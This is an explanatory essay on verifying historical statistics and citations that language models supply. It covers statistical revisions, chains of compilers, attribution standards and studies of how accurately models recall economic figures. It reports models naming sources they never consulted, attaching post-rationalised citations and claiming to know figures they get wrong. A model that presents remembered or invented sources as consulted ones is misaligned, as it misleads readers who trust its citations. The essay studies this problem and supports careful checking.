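# Why historical statistics from language models are hard to verify when the model supplies the sources

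## Historical figures, their sources and language models

A historical statistic is a number that describes a past population, economy or event, such as the number of people in a country, its wheat harvest or its unemployment rate. For most of the twentieth century, people who wanted one looked in a yearbook or a census volume, and later in a database. Many people now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The answer contains a number and often the name of a source.

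Sometimes the model has searched the web and read the source it cites. At other times it produces both the number and the source from its training, without looking anything up. The source is then another unverified claim, and it doesn't support the number until somebody checks it.

The row below is an invented example of what a model might put in a table.

> Ireland, 1845, population 8.3 million, source: Census of Ireland, 1845

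The row looks checkable. Before we check it, we explain what such a row contains and how a model can come to write one.

### The parts of a figure

Nobody can tell whether the number 4.1 is right without knowing what it measures and its unit, place and date. A *figure* is a number together with these details. The exact definition of the quantity and the version of the statistic matter as much, but tables often leave them out.

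Definitions cause trouble even with familiar quantities. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested how well a language model recalls American economic statistics, and first had to define each one. It defined inflation as the change in consumer prices over four quarters, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as the change over a single quarter, scaled up to a yearly rate. If an economy stands still for three quarters and then grows by 1 per cent in the fourth, its growth can correctly be given as 1 per cent over the four quarters or as about 4.1 per cent (1.01⁴ − 1) for the last quarter at a yearly rate.

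A population figure depends on who counts as an inhabitant and where the border runs. Countries differ in how they treat overseas workers, expatriates and undocumented immigrants, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. The site gives historical populations for today's borders, which makes it easier to compare one century with another, but its figures can differ from those in old yearbooks. A yearbook's total for Germany in 1900 includes Strasbourg, then a German city, which a total for today's borders leaves out.

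A statistic can also exist in several versions, because statistical offices publish an early estimate and revise it as they collect more information. A *vintage* is a statistic as it stood at a given time, before or after such revisions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages called ALFRED, and the FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) uses it to trace the estimates of one figure, the change in American employment in January 2008. On 1 February 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated a loss of 17,000 jobs. Five weeks later it put the loss at 22,000. By March 2021 the estimate for the same month was a gain of 11,000. All three numbers are official, and a writer could cite any of them honestly.

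Such revisions are routine. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises employment figures twice as late reports arrive from employers, and again to align them with state administrative records. American GDP went through eight comprehensive updates between 1991 and 2023. A figure given without its release date can therefore match one year's publication but not another's.

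### From the census to the database

Few people who quote an old population figure have seen the original record. The figure reaches them through a chain of compilers. An office counts people and publishes the result. A scholar gathers such results for many countries into one table. A database combines several of these tables, and a website republishes the database and adds a chart.

Our World in Data says it takes national populations for 1800 to 1949 from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation. Gapminder relies mainly on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which a research project called Clio Infra later improved. Maddison in turn drew on older material. A population figure for 1870 has therefore passed through several compilers since the original count, and any of them may have changed it.

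In *Documentation for Total Population for countries and territories*, Lindgren (2008) describes trying to trace population figures for the Gapminder series back to their primary sources. He looked up the sources that his sources had used, then the sources behind those, but reached the primary source in only a few cases. Many international compilations state their general principles but give no source for individual numbers.

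Lindgren is also frank about what fills the gaps. Where Maddison had nothing, he turned to another compilation, Mitchell's *International Historical Statistics*, then to other databases and to national statistical offices. After these came Wikipedia, the CIA's fact book and journalists' accounts. When every source ran out he used arithmetic. His example is Slovenia in 1910:

Slovenia (1910) = Yugoslavia (1910) × Slovenia (1950) / Yugoslavia (1950)

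The formula assumes that Slovenia's share of the Yugoslav population was the same in 1910, before two world wars, as in 1950. Yugoslavia was only created in 1918, so even the 1910 total in the formula is a reconstruction. The method is looser still for Estonia in 1820, because it assumes that the population grew as fast as that of neighbouring Lithuania. For some places, Lindgren guessed by copying the earliest available value back to the start of the series. He did this so that every country would appear on Gapminder's charts, and he writes that these guesses add no information. He advises against using the dataset for statistical analysis.

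The data come with a spreadsheet that records where each number came from and what compilers did to it. But when somebody copies a number out of the spreadsheet into a table without that documentation, readers can't tell whether it is a guess or a census total.

The database also has more than one version. Our World in Data's *Population*, the page for the current version of the series, lists one source up to 1799, Gapminder from 1800 to 1949 and United Nations estimates from 1950. It warns of possible breaks where the source changes. The site's earlier version used older editions of the first source and of the United Nations estimates. Someone who cites "Our World in Data" without a date doesn't specify which version they mean.

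### What a citation does for a reader

A citation shows where a figure came from, so that readers can check the source. The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) describes this as leaving a clear trail for later historians, who can retrace the steps of an argument and make sure the sources justify them.

The same statement objects to writers copying a reference to an archival document from someone else's book without looking at the document or mentioning the book. The document may well exist and contain what the writer reports, but the citation still misleads readers about where the writer found the information. With statistics, this can hide changes to the numbers. If a compiler adjusted a census total to fit modern borders, and a writer takes the adjusted number but cites the census, a reader who opens the census will find a different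 number and no explanation.

Good databases try to keep users from losing track of the original source. Our World in Data asks users to cite the underlying source and allows them to add that they obtained it "via Our World in Data". The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, which continues Maddison's work on incomes, requires users to credit the original papers it draws on.

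Most readers don't check references and assume that the writer consulted the sources. They make the same assumption about citations from chatbots. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with no citation, one citation or five. Some of the citations were relevant and some were random. People trusted the answers more when citations were present, even random ones, so a citation can raise a reader's confidence without giving any reason for it. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. This result is harder to interpret, because participants decided for themselves whether to check, and those with doubts may have been more likely to do so.

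An *attributed source* is one that a model names for a figure but that nobody has yet checked against the figure. It becomes a *verified source* when somebody opens it and finds the figure there, for the same quantity, place and date.

### How a language model writes a figure

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts with a nursery rhyme. Most people would complete "Mary had a little" with "lamb", and so would a model. Models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and long numbers usually break into several tokens.

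The model acquires this ability in training. It receives a stretch of real text and estimates how likely various tokens are to come next. A mathematical procedure compares the estimate with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside it, to make that token more likely next time. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text from books, websites and forums. Training produces a set of adjusted parameters but no collection of documents that the model could consult.

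A language model can produce facts by predicting text. CSET gives the example of a sentence that begins "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The most likely continuation is Kate Winslet's name, so a model that continues the sentence well also answers a question. A sentence that begins "The population of Portugal in 1864 was" works the same way. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one, perhaps the first digits of a number. It adds that token to the text and predicts the next one from the result. If the text continues with "source:" after the number, the model predicts a plausible title in the same way, without having looked up the number in a table or the title in a library catalogue.

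A chatbot first learns to predict the next word, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The further training and the reasoning change which tokens are likely, often for the better, but they do not give the model a document to consult.

The same question can also produce different answers, because the model usually draws the next token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Crane and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identical questions many times and compared the replies in pairs. The first 50 characters matched in 22 per cent of pairs at the normal setting, and in 42 per cent at a setting meant to remove most of the randomness.

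### Recall from memory and retrieval

The process described so far is *recall from memory*, in which the model answers from what training stored in its parameters, without consulting any documents. In *retrieval*, software searches for documents and adds their text to the model's input. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it can now copy a number from that text.

Many products let the model choose between searching the web and answering from memory, depending on the question, as the developer documentation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured how often four models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched; the paper's current version reports tests from August 2026. Of 783 questions about fixed facts from the past, the models searched for 602 to 681, depending on the model, and answered the rest from memory. The answers from memory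 were right 79 to 94 per cent of the time. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, so the models could not answer them correctly from memory. They searched for 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of these questions and were always wrong when they did not search.

A model that searches the web may not read any of the pages it finds. A search returns a list of links with a few lines of text under each, and the model can answer from those lines alone. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found in *Retrieved but Not Read* that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did so in 53.6 per cent of the cases in which it searched the live web. In a controlled set-up with a fixed list of results, the same model did so in only 9.9 per cent of cases.

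A reader who has only the finished answer may be unable to tell whether the model looked up a figure and its source or wrote them from memory. In OpenAI's system, a response that involves a search includes a list of links and a separate record of the searches and any pages the model opened. That record is not part of the answer's text, so when somebody pastes the answer into a spreadsheet or a school essay, only the number and the words "source: such-and-such" remain, and a model can write those equally well from memory. *Verification & Citation*, a guide for historians who work with language models, warns that a wrong answer has exactly the same tone as a correct one.

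Even the full record would not always show where a particular number came from, because a model can retrieve a document and still answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this with questions for which a model had retrieved passages containing the answer. The researchers replaced the correct value in those passages with a false one and asked again. A model relying on the passages would now give the false value, so one that still gave the original must have used its memory. In the four larger models of the six tested, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, against 93 to 98 per cent of the claims from the passages. A citation was therefore almost useless as a sign of where a claim came from. These were small open models, far less capable than today's best, and claims from memory made up only 8 to 16 per cent of the cases that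 the test could decide.

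## What separates an attributed source from a verified one

The invented row about Ireland cites an 1845 census that never took place. Ireland held censuses in 1841 and 1851. The row's number is still plausible, since the 1841 census counted about 8.2 million people, so a reader has to check another source to discover the problem.

A source is attributed or verified only for a particular figure. If a reader opens the 1841 census and finds the population of Cork, the census becomes a verified source for that figure but remains only an attributed source for the population of Galway in the next row.

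Asking the model whether its source is real doesn't turn an attributed source into a verified one, because the model can also write its answer from memory. *GhostCite* (2026) tested how well language models tell valid citations from invalid ones. On average they were right 38 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) distinguish checking a source from checking a fact in *RefVerifier*, which describes a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts. A fact-checker may use any evidence to decide whether a claim is true, while someone who checks a reference asks only whether the named source supports the claim. A historical statistic can therefore pass one check and fail the other.

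### Four tests for a source

An attributed source becomes a verified one when it passes four tests:

- The work exists.
- Someone can open it.
- It contains the number.
- The number means the same thing there as in the model's answer.

A cited source can exist and be on the right topic without supporting the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7 per cent of the linked pages were on the right topic, but only 47.7 per cent supported the claim. Another language model judged the pages and counted doubtful cases as failures, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

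To check whether a cited work exists, readers usually start with a catalogue or a search engine, and both can mislead. *GhostCite* used software to look for about 2.2 million citations from computer science papers. The software flagged 2,530 that it could not match to a known work. When people looked these up by hand, which took about a month, 1,301 turned out to be valid and 603 remained untraceable. Most of the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a work does not exist, especially for an old yearbook that databases of journal articles may never have listed.

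A reader can also mistake an index entry for proof that a paper exists. One of the untraceable papers had an entry in Google Scholar only because other papers cited it. The researchers found no copy, and its volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records.

A source remains attributed, not verified, until someone can open it. Mocan and colleagues used a tool to look for the full text of 992 references and obtained 57.6 per cent. Of the 421 they could not obtain, 231 had no free copy anywhere on the web. The tool obtained 90 per cent of works from 2020 to 2022 but only 45 per cent of those from before 2015, and historical statistics often come from much older works. A library may hold a volume that the web lacks, so a source that won't open online may still be verified later.

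The reader also has to open the right work. When Mocan and colleagues audited the files their tool had downloaded, 93 per cent matched the cited work. It is easy to open the wrong edition of a yearbook that appears under the same title every year.

The simplest way to check whether a source supports an answer is to search it for the answer's exact text. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) defines this check as a function that equals 1 if the text occurs word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. The check works poorly for statistics. The 1841 census gives a population of 8,175,124, so a search for "8.2 million" finds nothing, even though the number is rounded correctly. A search for "8.2" in a long report may find a percentage unrelated to population.

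Readers can find a statistic in its source more easily when the citation includes a table or page number. FORCE11's *Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles* (2014), a standard for citing research data, calls for enough information to confirm that a reader has retrieved the same portion, time period and version that the writer cited. A citation such as "Source: World Bank" provides far too little information for that check.

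The quantity, unit, territory, date and vintage in a claim all have to match those in its source. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traces a number whose quantity changed as people repeated it. Many articles claim that lichens cover 8 per cent of the world's land, or something similar. The number comes from a 1987 paper by Larson, which gives roughly 8 per cent as the share of land that lichens *dominate*. At least 18 of the 76 journal articles that repeat the statistic replaced dominance with another quantity, such as cover or diversity. Someone who checks one of these articles against the 1987 paper will find "8%" there and may not notice that it refers to a different quantity.

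The other details can go wrong in the same way. A harvest in tons may mean American short tons of about 907 kilograms or metric tonnes of 1,000 kilograms. A population may refer to census day or the middle of the year. Figures can also differ in the borders they use, as with the totals for Germany in 1900, or in the revision they come from, as with the estimates of American jobs in January 2008.

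Sometimes a source doesn't give enough detail to decide whether it supports the statistic. A table may have the heading "Population" and no note on which borders it uses. The RefVerifier tool has a separate verdict for such cases, "not enough information". A reader needs one as well, and a source that receives it remains attributed rather than verified.

### Attribution to identified sources

Before chatbots became common, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) set out a formal standard for supported statements called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s*, made by a system at a certain time, meets the standard if the system provides *P*, one or more passages from some collection of documents, and an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*".

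In their example, *P* is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. A listener would agree that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not state his age, but it follows from the two dates by simple arithmetic.

The statement must also make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't identify the person, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say when. Similarly, nobody can judge whether a census supports "8.3 million", or even "population 8.3 million", without the place and date.

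A total can depend on unstated assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues add the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes. The sum is supported only if a reader knows which films belong to the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the cinema versions. If a model adds up the populations of a country's provinces, a reader has to confirm that no province is missing and that all the counts are from the same date.

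A statement can meet the standard for attribution even if its source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to be judged separately. If a yearbook contains a misprint and a model repeats it, the figure is attributable to the yearbook but false.

The lichen statistic shows how large this gap can be. According to Drotos and colleagues, the lichen specialist Vernon Ahmadjian mentioned the 8 per cent figure in a seminar in 1974, and no student asked for the evidence. Larson, one of the students, used the number in a conference talk and then in the 1987 paper, without giving evidence or naming Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian published the number and credited Larson, apparently unaware that it went back to the 1974 seminar. Later authors could then cite two experts for a number that nobody had measured. The 1987 paper passes all four tests for the statement that lichens dominate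 about 8 per cent of the land, so it is a verified source for a figure with no evidence behind it. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes another tool for checking manuscripts, therefore also requires the evidence beneath the cited work to be sound.

### Did the answer depend on the source?

The four tests compare a figure with a document, and a reader can carry them out without knowing anything about the model. Whether the model used the document is a separate question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper about answers based on retrieved documents, use two terms to keep the questions apart. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if three conditions hold:

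- The model retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model retrieves a document that gives Berlin as the capital. If the model takes its answer from this document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model could also answer from memory and cite the document because it gives the same answer. The answer and the citation would be identical in both cases. The second kind of citation is called post-rationalised, and researchers have found such citations in experiments.

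A source that a model names purely from memory can't be faithful in this sense, because the model retrieved nothing. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

Worledge and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies training documents that influenced an answer, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies documents that support it, whether or not they were in the training data. A census table might do both if the model learned the number from it during training. Support is much easier to check than influence, because an ordinary reader can't search a commercial model's training data, and methods for tracing influence sometimes pick out documents unrelated to the answer's content.

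Even after a reader has found the figure in the cited document, how the model arrived at it still matters, most of all when sources disagree. Suppose a model retrieves five documents with five different estimates of a famine's death toll and cites the document whose estimate matches its memory. The citation is correct, but the reader doesn't learn why the model chose that document or that the other four estimates exist.

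### Four hard cases

Suppose historians conclude that Ireland did have 8.3 million people in 1845. The invented row would then contain the right number and a source that doesn't exist. The fake reference doesn't make the number false, but it can't support the number either, so the reader needs a different source. Perhaps the model garbled "Census of Ireland, 1841", which would make this a corrupted reference to a real work. Correcting the reference still wouldn't support the row, because the 1841 census gives a different number for a different year.

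Suppose a row gives Ireland's population in 1841 as 8.8 million and cites that year's census. The census exists, but its figure is 8,175,124. This is an unsupported citation, because the census is not a verified source for 8.8 million. The reader can correct the number and keep the census as a verified source for the corrected figure.

Another row gives 8,175,124 for 1841 and cites the same census, but the model wrote both from memory without opening the census. Once the reader finds the number there, the reader has verified the source. The citation is correct but not faithful, so the reader may now cite the census but shouldn't write that the model took the number from it. Before the check, this row looked no more reliable than the one with 8.8 million.

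People also cite works they have not opened. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) traces a well-known story about spinach. In 1995 K. Sune Larsson wrote in a medical journal that spinach gained its reputation for iron in the 1930s because a misplaced decimal point made its iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin. An author who has read only Larsson could honestly cite Larsson, or "Hamblin, cited in Larsson". Citing Hamblin alone would be what the essay calls an academic lie. It would also hide the fact that Hamblin's article gives no evidence that anyone misplaced the decimal point.

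Such copying seems to be common. *Theory of citing* (2011) examines misprints in citations to famous papers. For one of these papers, 196 citations contained misprints, but there were only 45 different misprints, so most must have been copied from other reference lists. The paper's model of this process implies that people copy about 70 to 90 per cent of scientific citations from other papers. Copying a reference doesn't prove that someone skipped the work itself, since they may have read it and still copied its details from elsewhere. In the *GhostCite* survey, though, 13 of the 75 researchers who used AI tools said that they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

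A citation to an unread source has the same weakness whether a person or a model wrote it, because nobody has compared the claim with the source. But a person who copies a citation has at least seen it somewhere and can name that place. In the research manual *Evidence Explained*, the genealogist Elizabeth Shown Mills tells researchers not to cite sources they have not used. Someone who consults an online index to church records should cite the index, she explains, because whoever made it may have misread a name. A model that writes from memory has not consulted an index or article that it could cite instead.

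### Why a citation alone is not evidence

The claim that an attributed source doesn't support a figure rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The model wrote the figure from memory, without opening a document.
2. It wrote the name of the source from memory too, so the name doesn't show that the source contains the figure.
3. The citation is then evidence for the figure only if the model attaches citations more often to right figures than to wrong ones.
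4. The reader has no good reason to think that it does.

It follows that the citation gives the reader no good reason to trust the figure more.

The third premise comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The University of Dundee's *5.6 Updating odds* gives it as

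posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a figure is correct before considering whether it has a citation, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing that it has one. The likelihood ratio is the share of correct figures that have a citation divided by the share of incorrect figures that do.

Suppose a language model supplies 1,000 historical statistics, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and attaches a citation to 90 per cent of each group. Citations then accompany 540 right statistics and 360 wrong ones. A statistic with a citation has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the same as one picked at random from all 1,000.

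Suppose the model still cites a source for 90 per cent of the right figures, but for only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The ratio is 3. There are 540 right figures with citations and 120 wrong ones, so the odds rise to 4.5, and a cited figure has about an 82 per cent chance of being right. A missing citation becomes a warning, because only 60 of the 340 figures without one are right.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. A famous statistic may have appeared many times in the training data, often next to its source, and the model may have learned both. With an obscure statistic, it may have learned neither and leave the source out, which would push the ratio above 1. But many users ask for a table with a source in every row. If the model complies, it attaches a citation to every figure, right or wrong, and the ratio is exactly 1.

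Models can also cite indiscriminately without such a request, as the larger models did in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. That experiment concerned where a claim came from, not whether it was true, so it doesn't give the ratio needed here.

Even when every row has a source, answers that name a particular statistical office might be right more often than answers that name a vague "historical estimate". Researchers can test this, and some have measured the accuracy of answers that name the World Bank. A reader who knew how often a model was right when it named a given source for a given kind of question could judge how likely a new answer is to be right, but still wouldn't know whether the number is in the source.

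Opening the source gives much stronger evidence, because a wrong number is unlikely to appear by chance in the table the model cited, with the right place and date beside it. If the number is there, the reader can rely on the table instead of the model.

### A source as a lead

Unlike a bare number, a named source also tells the reader where to look, even if it proves nothing by itself. "Census of Ireland, 1841" directs the reader to the right publication. Even a citation of the nonexistent census of 1845 might lead someone to a list of Irish censuses, and from there to the real ones on either side of the famine.

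But a lead can be useful even when the figure is wrong, because of what the reader finds by following it. In the row with 8.8 million people, the citation led to the census that refuted the number. *Evidence Explained* treats leads from human authors similarly. When another writer cites an original record, the researcher should examine the record, may then cite it directly, and might credit the writer for pointing to it.

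Leads can also waste time, because a reader who searches for a fabricated reference may try several catalogues and still not be sure that the work doesn't exist. Someone who passes on a model's table without checking it can avoid misleading others by changing the last column's heading from "Source" to "Source named by the model, not checked".

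## How models recall historical figures, and how far off they are

A model that writes from memory can give the right number, so readers need to know how often its numbers are wrong and by how much. Crane and colleagues measured this for the Federal Reserve Board. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web search or documents, for quarterly American figures from the 1940s onwards on growth in GDP and industrial production, consumer price inflation, and the unemployment rate.

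These series are close to a best case for a language model. The American government publishes them on a fixed schedule, newspapers report them, and economists have discussed them for decades. A model's training data probably contains far less about the Portuguese wheat harvest of 1880.

### One number for every quarter

The prompt asked for "a numeric point estimate, not a range" and told the model to estimate if it was unsure. The researchers adopted this wording because the model had often given a range or no answer to earlier versions. The results therefore describe how the model responds when it is told to give a number, much as it is when a user asks for a table with a value in every cell.

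The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the replies. For GDP growth, replies about the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points on average. Most users ask once, so they should expect somewhat larger errors than the study reports.

A sample reply in the slides by Crane and colleagues shows how the model can arrive at a number by guessing. Asked for GDP growth in the last quarter of 1945, the model cited the end of the war in August and the shift to peacetime production. Its reply also said that consumer demand might have softened the fall and that first estimates tend to be moderate. From these points it estimated a range of −2 to −5 per cent, then settled on −3.5 per cent. It did not recall a published value, and the current official quarterly series only begins in 1947.

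### Errors by decade

The study reports the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Large errors count for more than in a plain average. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points average 2 points but have an RMSE of about 2.4. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, measured against today's revised data.

| Decade | GDP growth | Industrial production growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate |
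|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | 14.66 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 13.45 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 7.41 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 7.59 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 5.25 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 3.74 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 2.77 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

For unemployment in the 2010s, the model was typically within a tenth of a percentage point, which is as precise as the rate newspapers print. For GDP growth in the same decade, it was off by about one percentage point, when growth averaged only a little over 2 per cent a year. Its growth figures followed recessions and recoveries well but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. A reader who confirms a few unemployment rates therefore learns little about the accuracy of the growth rates.

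The model's errors in the table may be smaller for recent decades because it remembers them better, because the economy was calmer, or both. More was written online about recent decades, but Crane and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the model remembers them better, because the American economy was also more volatile in the earlier decades. Someone who knew nothing and answered "3 per cent" for every quarter would also make larger errors in the 1950s than in the 2010s. The model's growth rate for 1953 is likely to be far off whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the pattern to another country, where the calm and volatile decades may come in a different order.

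Errors for most of the series roughly doubled over the year before April 2024, when the model's training data ended. The sample is small, but the increase has a plausible explanation. Books and academic papers about a period appear months or years after it, so the training data contained less about 2023 than data collected a few years later would. The model also gave figures for quarters after the cutoff, up to 2027. Its reasoning showed that these were forecasts, but the numbers looked like all the others.

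### Mixing first and revised values

Some of the models' errors in recalling GDP growth can be traced to a cause. GDP growth figures, like the job figures for January 2008, are revised after they are first published. Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure and tested whether the first estimate had influenced the answer.

If the model remembered only the revised values, the first estimates would not help to predict its answers once the revised values were known. The researchers checked this with a regression, a method that finds the weights with which published values best reproduce the model's answers. For 1980 to 2019 it gave

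model's answer ≈ 0.824 + 0.336 × first estimate + 0.520 × revised value

The first estimate has a substantial weight, although the prompt asked for the other vintage. The researchers also fitted a simpler version without the constant, in which the two weights must add up to 1. The weights were then 0.408 for the first estimate and 0.592 for the revised value. Suppose the government first reported growth of 2.0 per cent and later revised it to 3.0. The simpler equation predicts an answer of

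0.408 × 2.0 + 0.592 × 3.0 ≈ 2.6

Asking for the first estimate instead changed the weights to 0.656 and 0.344, which gives about 2.3 in this example. Naming the vintage helped, but the other vintage still affected the answer.

The regression weights describe all 160 quarters together, so they can't show how the model reached any one answer. Each answer in the regression is an average of ten replies. If the model wrote 2.0 in four replies and 3.0 in the other six, the average would be 2.6, even though every reply matched a published number. The regression would give the same result if the model wrote 2.6 every time. In both cases, a user who asks for the revised value can't rely on getting it.

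The training data probably explain this. News reports cover the first estimate on the day it appears, while later revisions get little attention outside specialist circles. Many texts also give a growth rate without specifying whether it is a first estimate or a revised value. For the 2010s, the model was more accurate when asked for first estimates (RMSE 0.55) than for revised values (1.07), but for the 1980s and 1990s it was slightly less accurate on first estimates.

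The model also gave unreliable answers about when each figure came out. For 13 monthly series, the researchers asked which month's data was the latest available on dates in 2014 and early 2015. On 20.2 per cent of those dates, more than half of the replies for at least one series named data that the government had not yet released. A user who asks what was known on a certain day may therefore get a figure from a later release.

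### Mixing neighbouring quarters

The model's GDP series was much smoother than the real one, as if each answer were partly an average of the quarters around it. Crane and colleagues tested for this in four steps:

1. They asked for the first estimate of growth in a quarter and told the model not to use any later data.
2. They subtracted the answer from the published first estimate to get the model's error.
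3. They took growth in the following quarter and subtracted what professional forecasters had predicted for it. The remainder is a surprise that almost nobody could have known in advance.
4. They checked whether the error was related to the surprise.

An answer based only on the past should be unrelated to the next quarter's surprise. The researchers found no relationship in a simple comparison. When they adjusted for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for the forecast for the next quarter, a one-point surprise was associated with an answer 0.27 points higher in 1960 to 1989, and 0.16 points higher in 1990 to 2024, excluding the pandemic year 2020. Over the whole period from 1960 to 2024, the relationship was not significant even with these adjustments.

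The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is clearly weaker than the evidence for mixed vintages. If smoothing were the main source of error, the simple comparison should have shown it. The forecasters may also have overlooked information available at the time, which would make the "surprise" partly predictable.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) provides newer evidence that is similar but inconclusive. The researchers gave seven small open models a date between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether American growth in that quarter was above or below 2 per cent. They scored how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so 0.5 would normally mean guessing. Models trained only on earlier text, which could not know most of the answers, still reached up to 0.64, apparently from general associations with dates and eras. The seven models scored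 0.70 to 0.82 on the same quarter in different years, but only 0.53 to 0.62 on quarters within a single year, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

We would expect this if the models recalled which years were good or bad but not individual quarters. However, few years had both strong and weak quarters, so the test could easily have missed more detailed recall.

### Numbers that match no published table

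Readers can often trace an ordinary mistake to its source. If a model gives the first estimate instead of the revised one, a reader can find the number in an archive of old releases. If it gives the value for the wrong quarter, the number is a row or two away in the same table.

A number that blends several figures may not appear in any publication. Suppose growth in three successive quarters was 1.0, 4.0 and 2.5 per cent, and a model's answer for the middle quarter is a weighted average, with 50 per cent of the weight on that quarter and 25 per cent on each neighbour. That gives 2.9 per cent. A reader who looks up the quarter finds 4.0, then searches earlier releases and neighbouring rows without finding 2.9. The reader can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from a vintage they haven't found or was never published.

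A number that a model has blended from several others will sometimes match a published one by chance, because most growth rates lie within a few points of each other and have one decimal place. A reader who searches enough vintages and neighbouring quarters is likely to find a match. The match is little evidence for the model's number unless the place, date and vintage are the ones the model gave.

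### Better recall in other tests

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports more exact recall by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When asked for economic and financial data, the model gave unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point, precise quarterly growth rates, and the exact closing level of the S&P 500 share index on certain dates.

They also asked the model whether growth in a given quarter was above 2.5 per cent, and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. Its answers were right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98 per cent for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, they were right only 40 per cent of the time.

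Crane and colleagues noticed the difference from their own results and suggest that the model or the prompt may explain it. The scoring also differs, since answering a yes-or-no question is easier than giving a number. But growth is often close to the 2.5 per cent cutoff, so an error of one point would often give the wrong answer. GPT-4o therefore probably recalled GDP growth better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

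When a model recalls some values in a table exactly, that is only weak evidence that the other values are correct. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the perfectly recalled values as scattered, apparently at random, across dates and kinds of data. In the later version, they find that recall of share prices tends to be better for well-known companies and recent periods.

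*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests models, including a newer one, on 2,226 American facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each statistic or price, the model chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 per cent. The right answer was always the value published at the time.

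Many statistics change little from month to month, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous month's value. The researchers excluded the questions where this would work, 47 per cent of those with numerical answers. That left 1,340 harder facts, on which guessing would score about 27 per cent. In a separate question, they asked the model to choose a value and label it as known or guessed.

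| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

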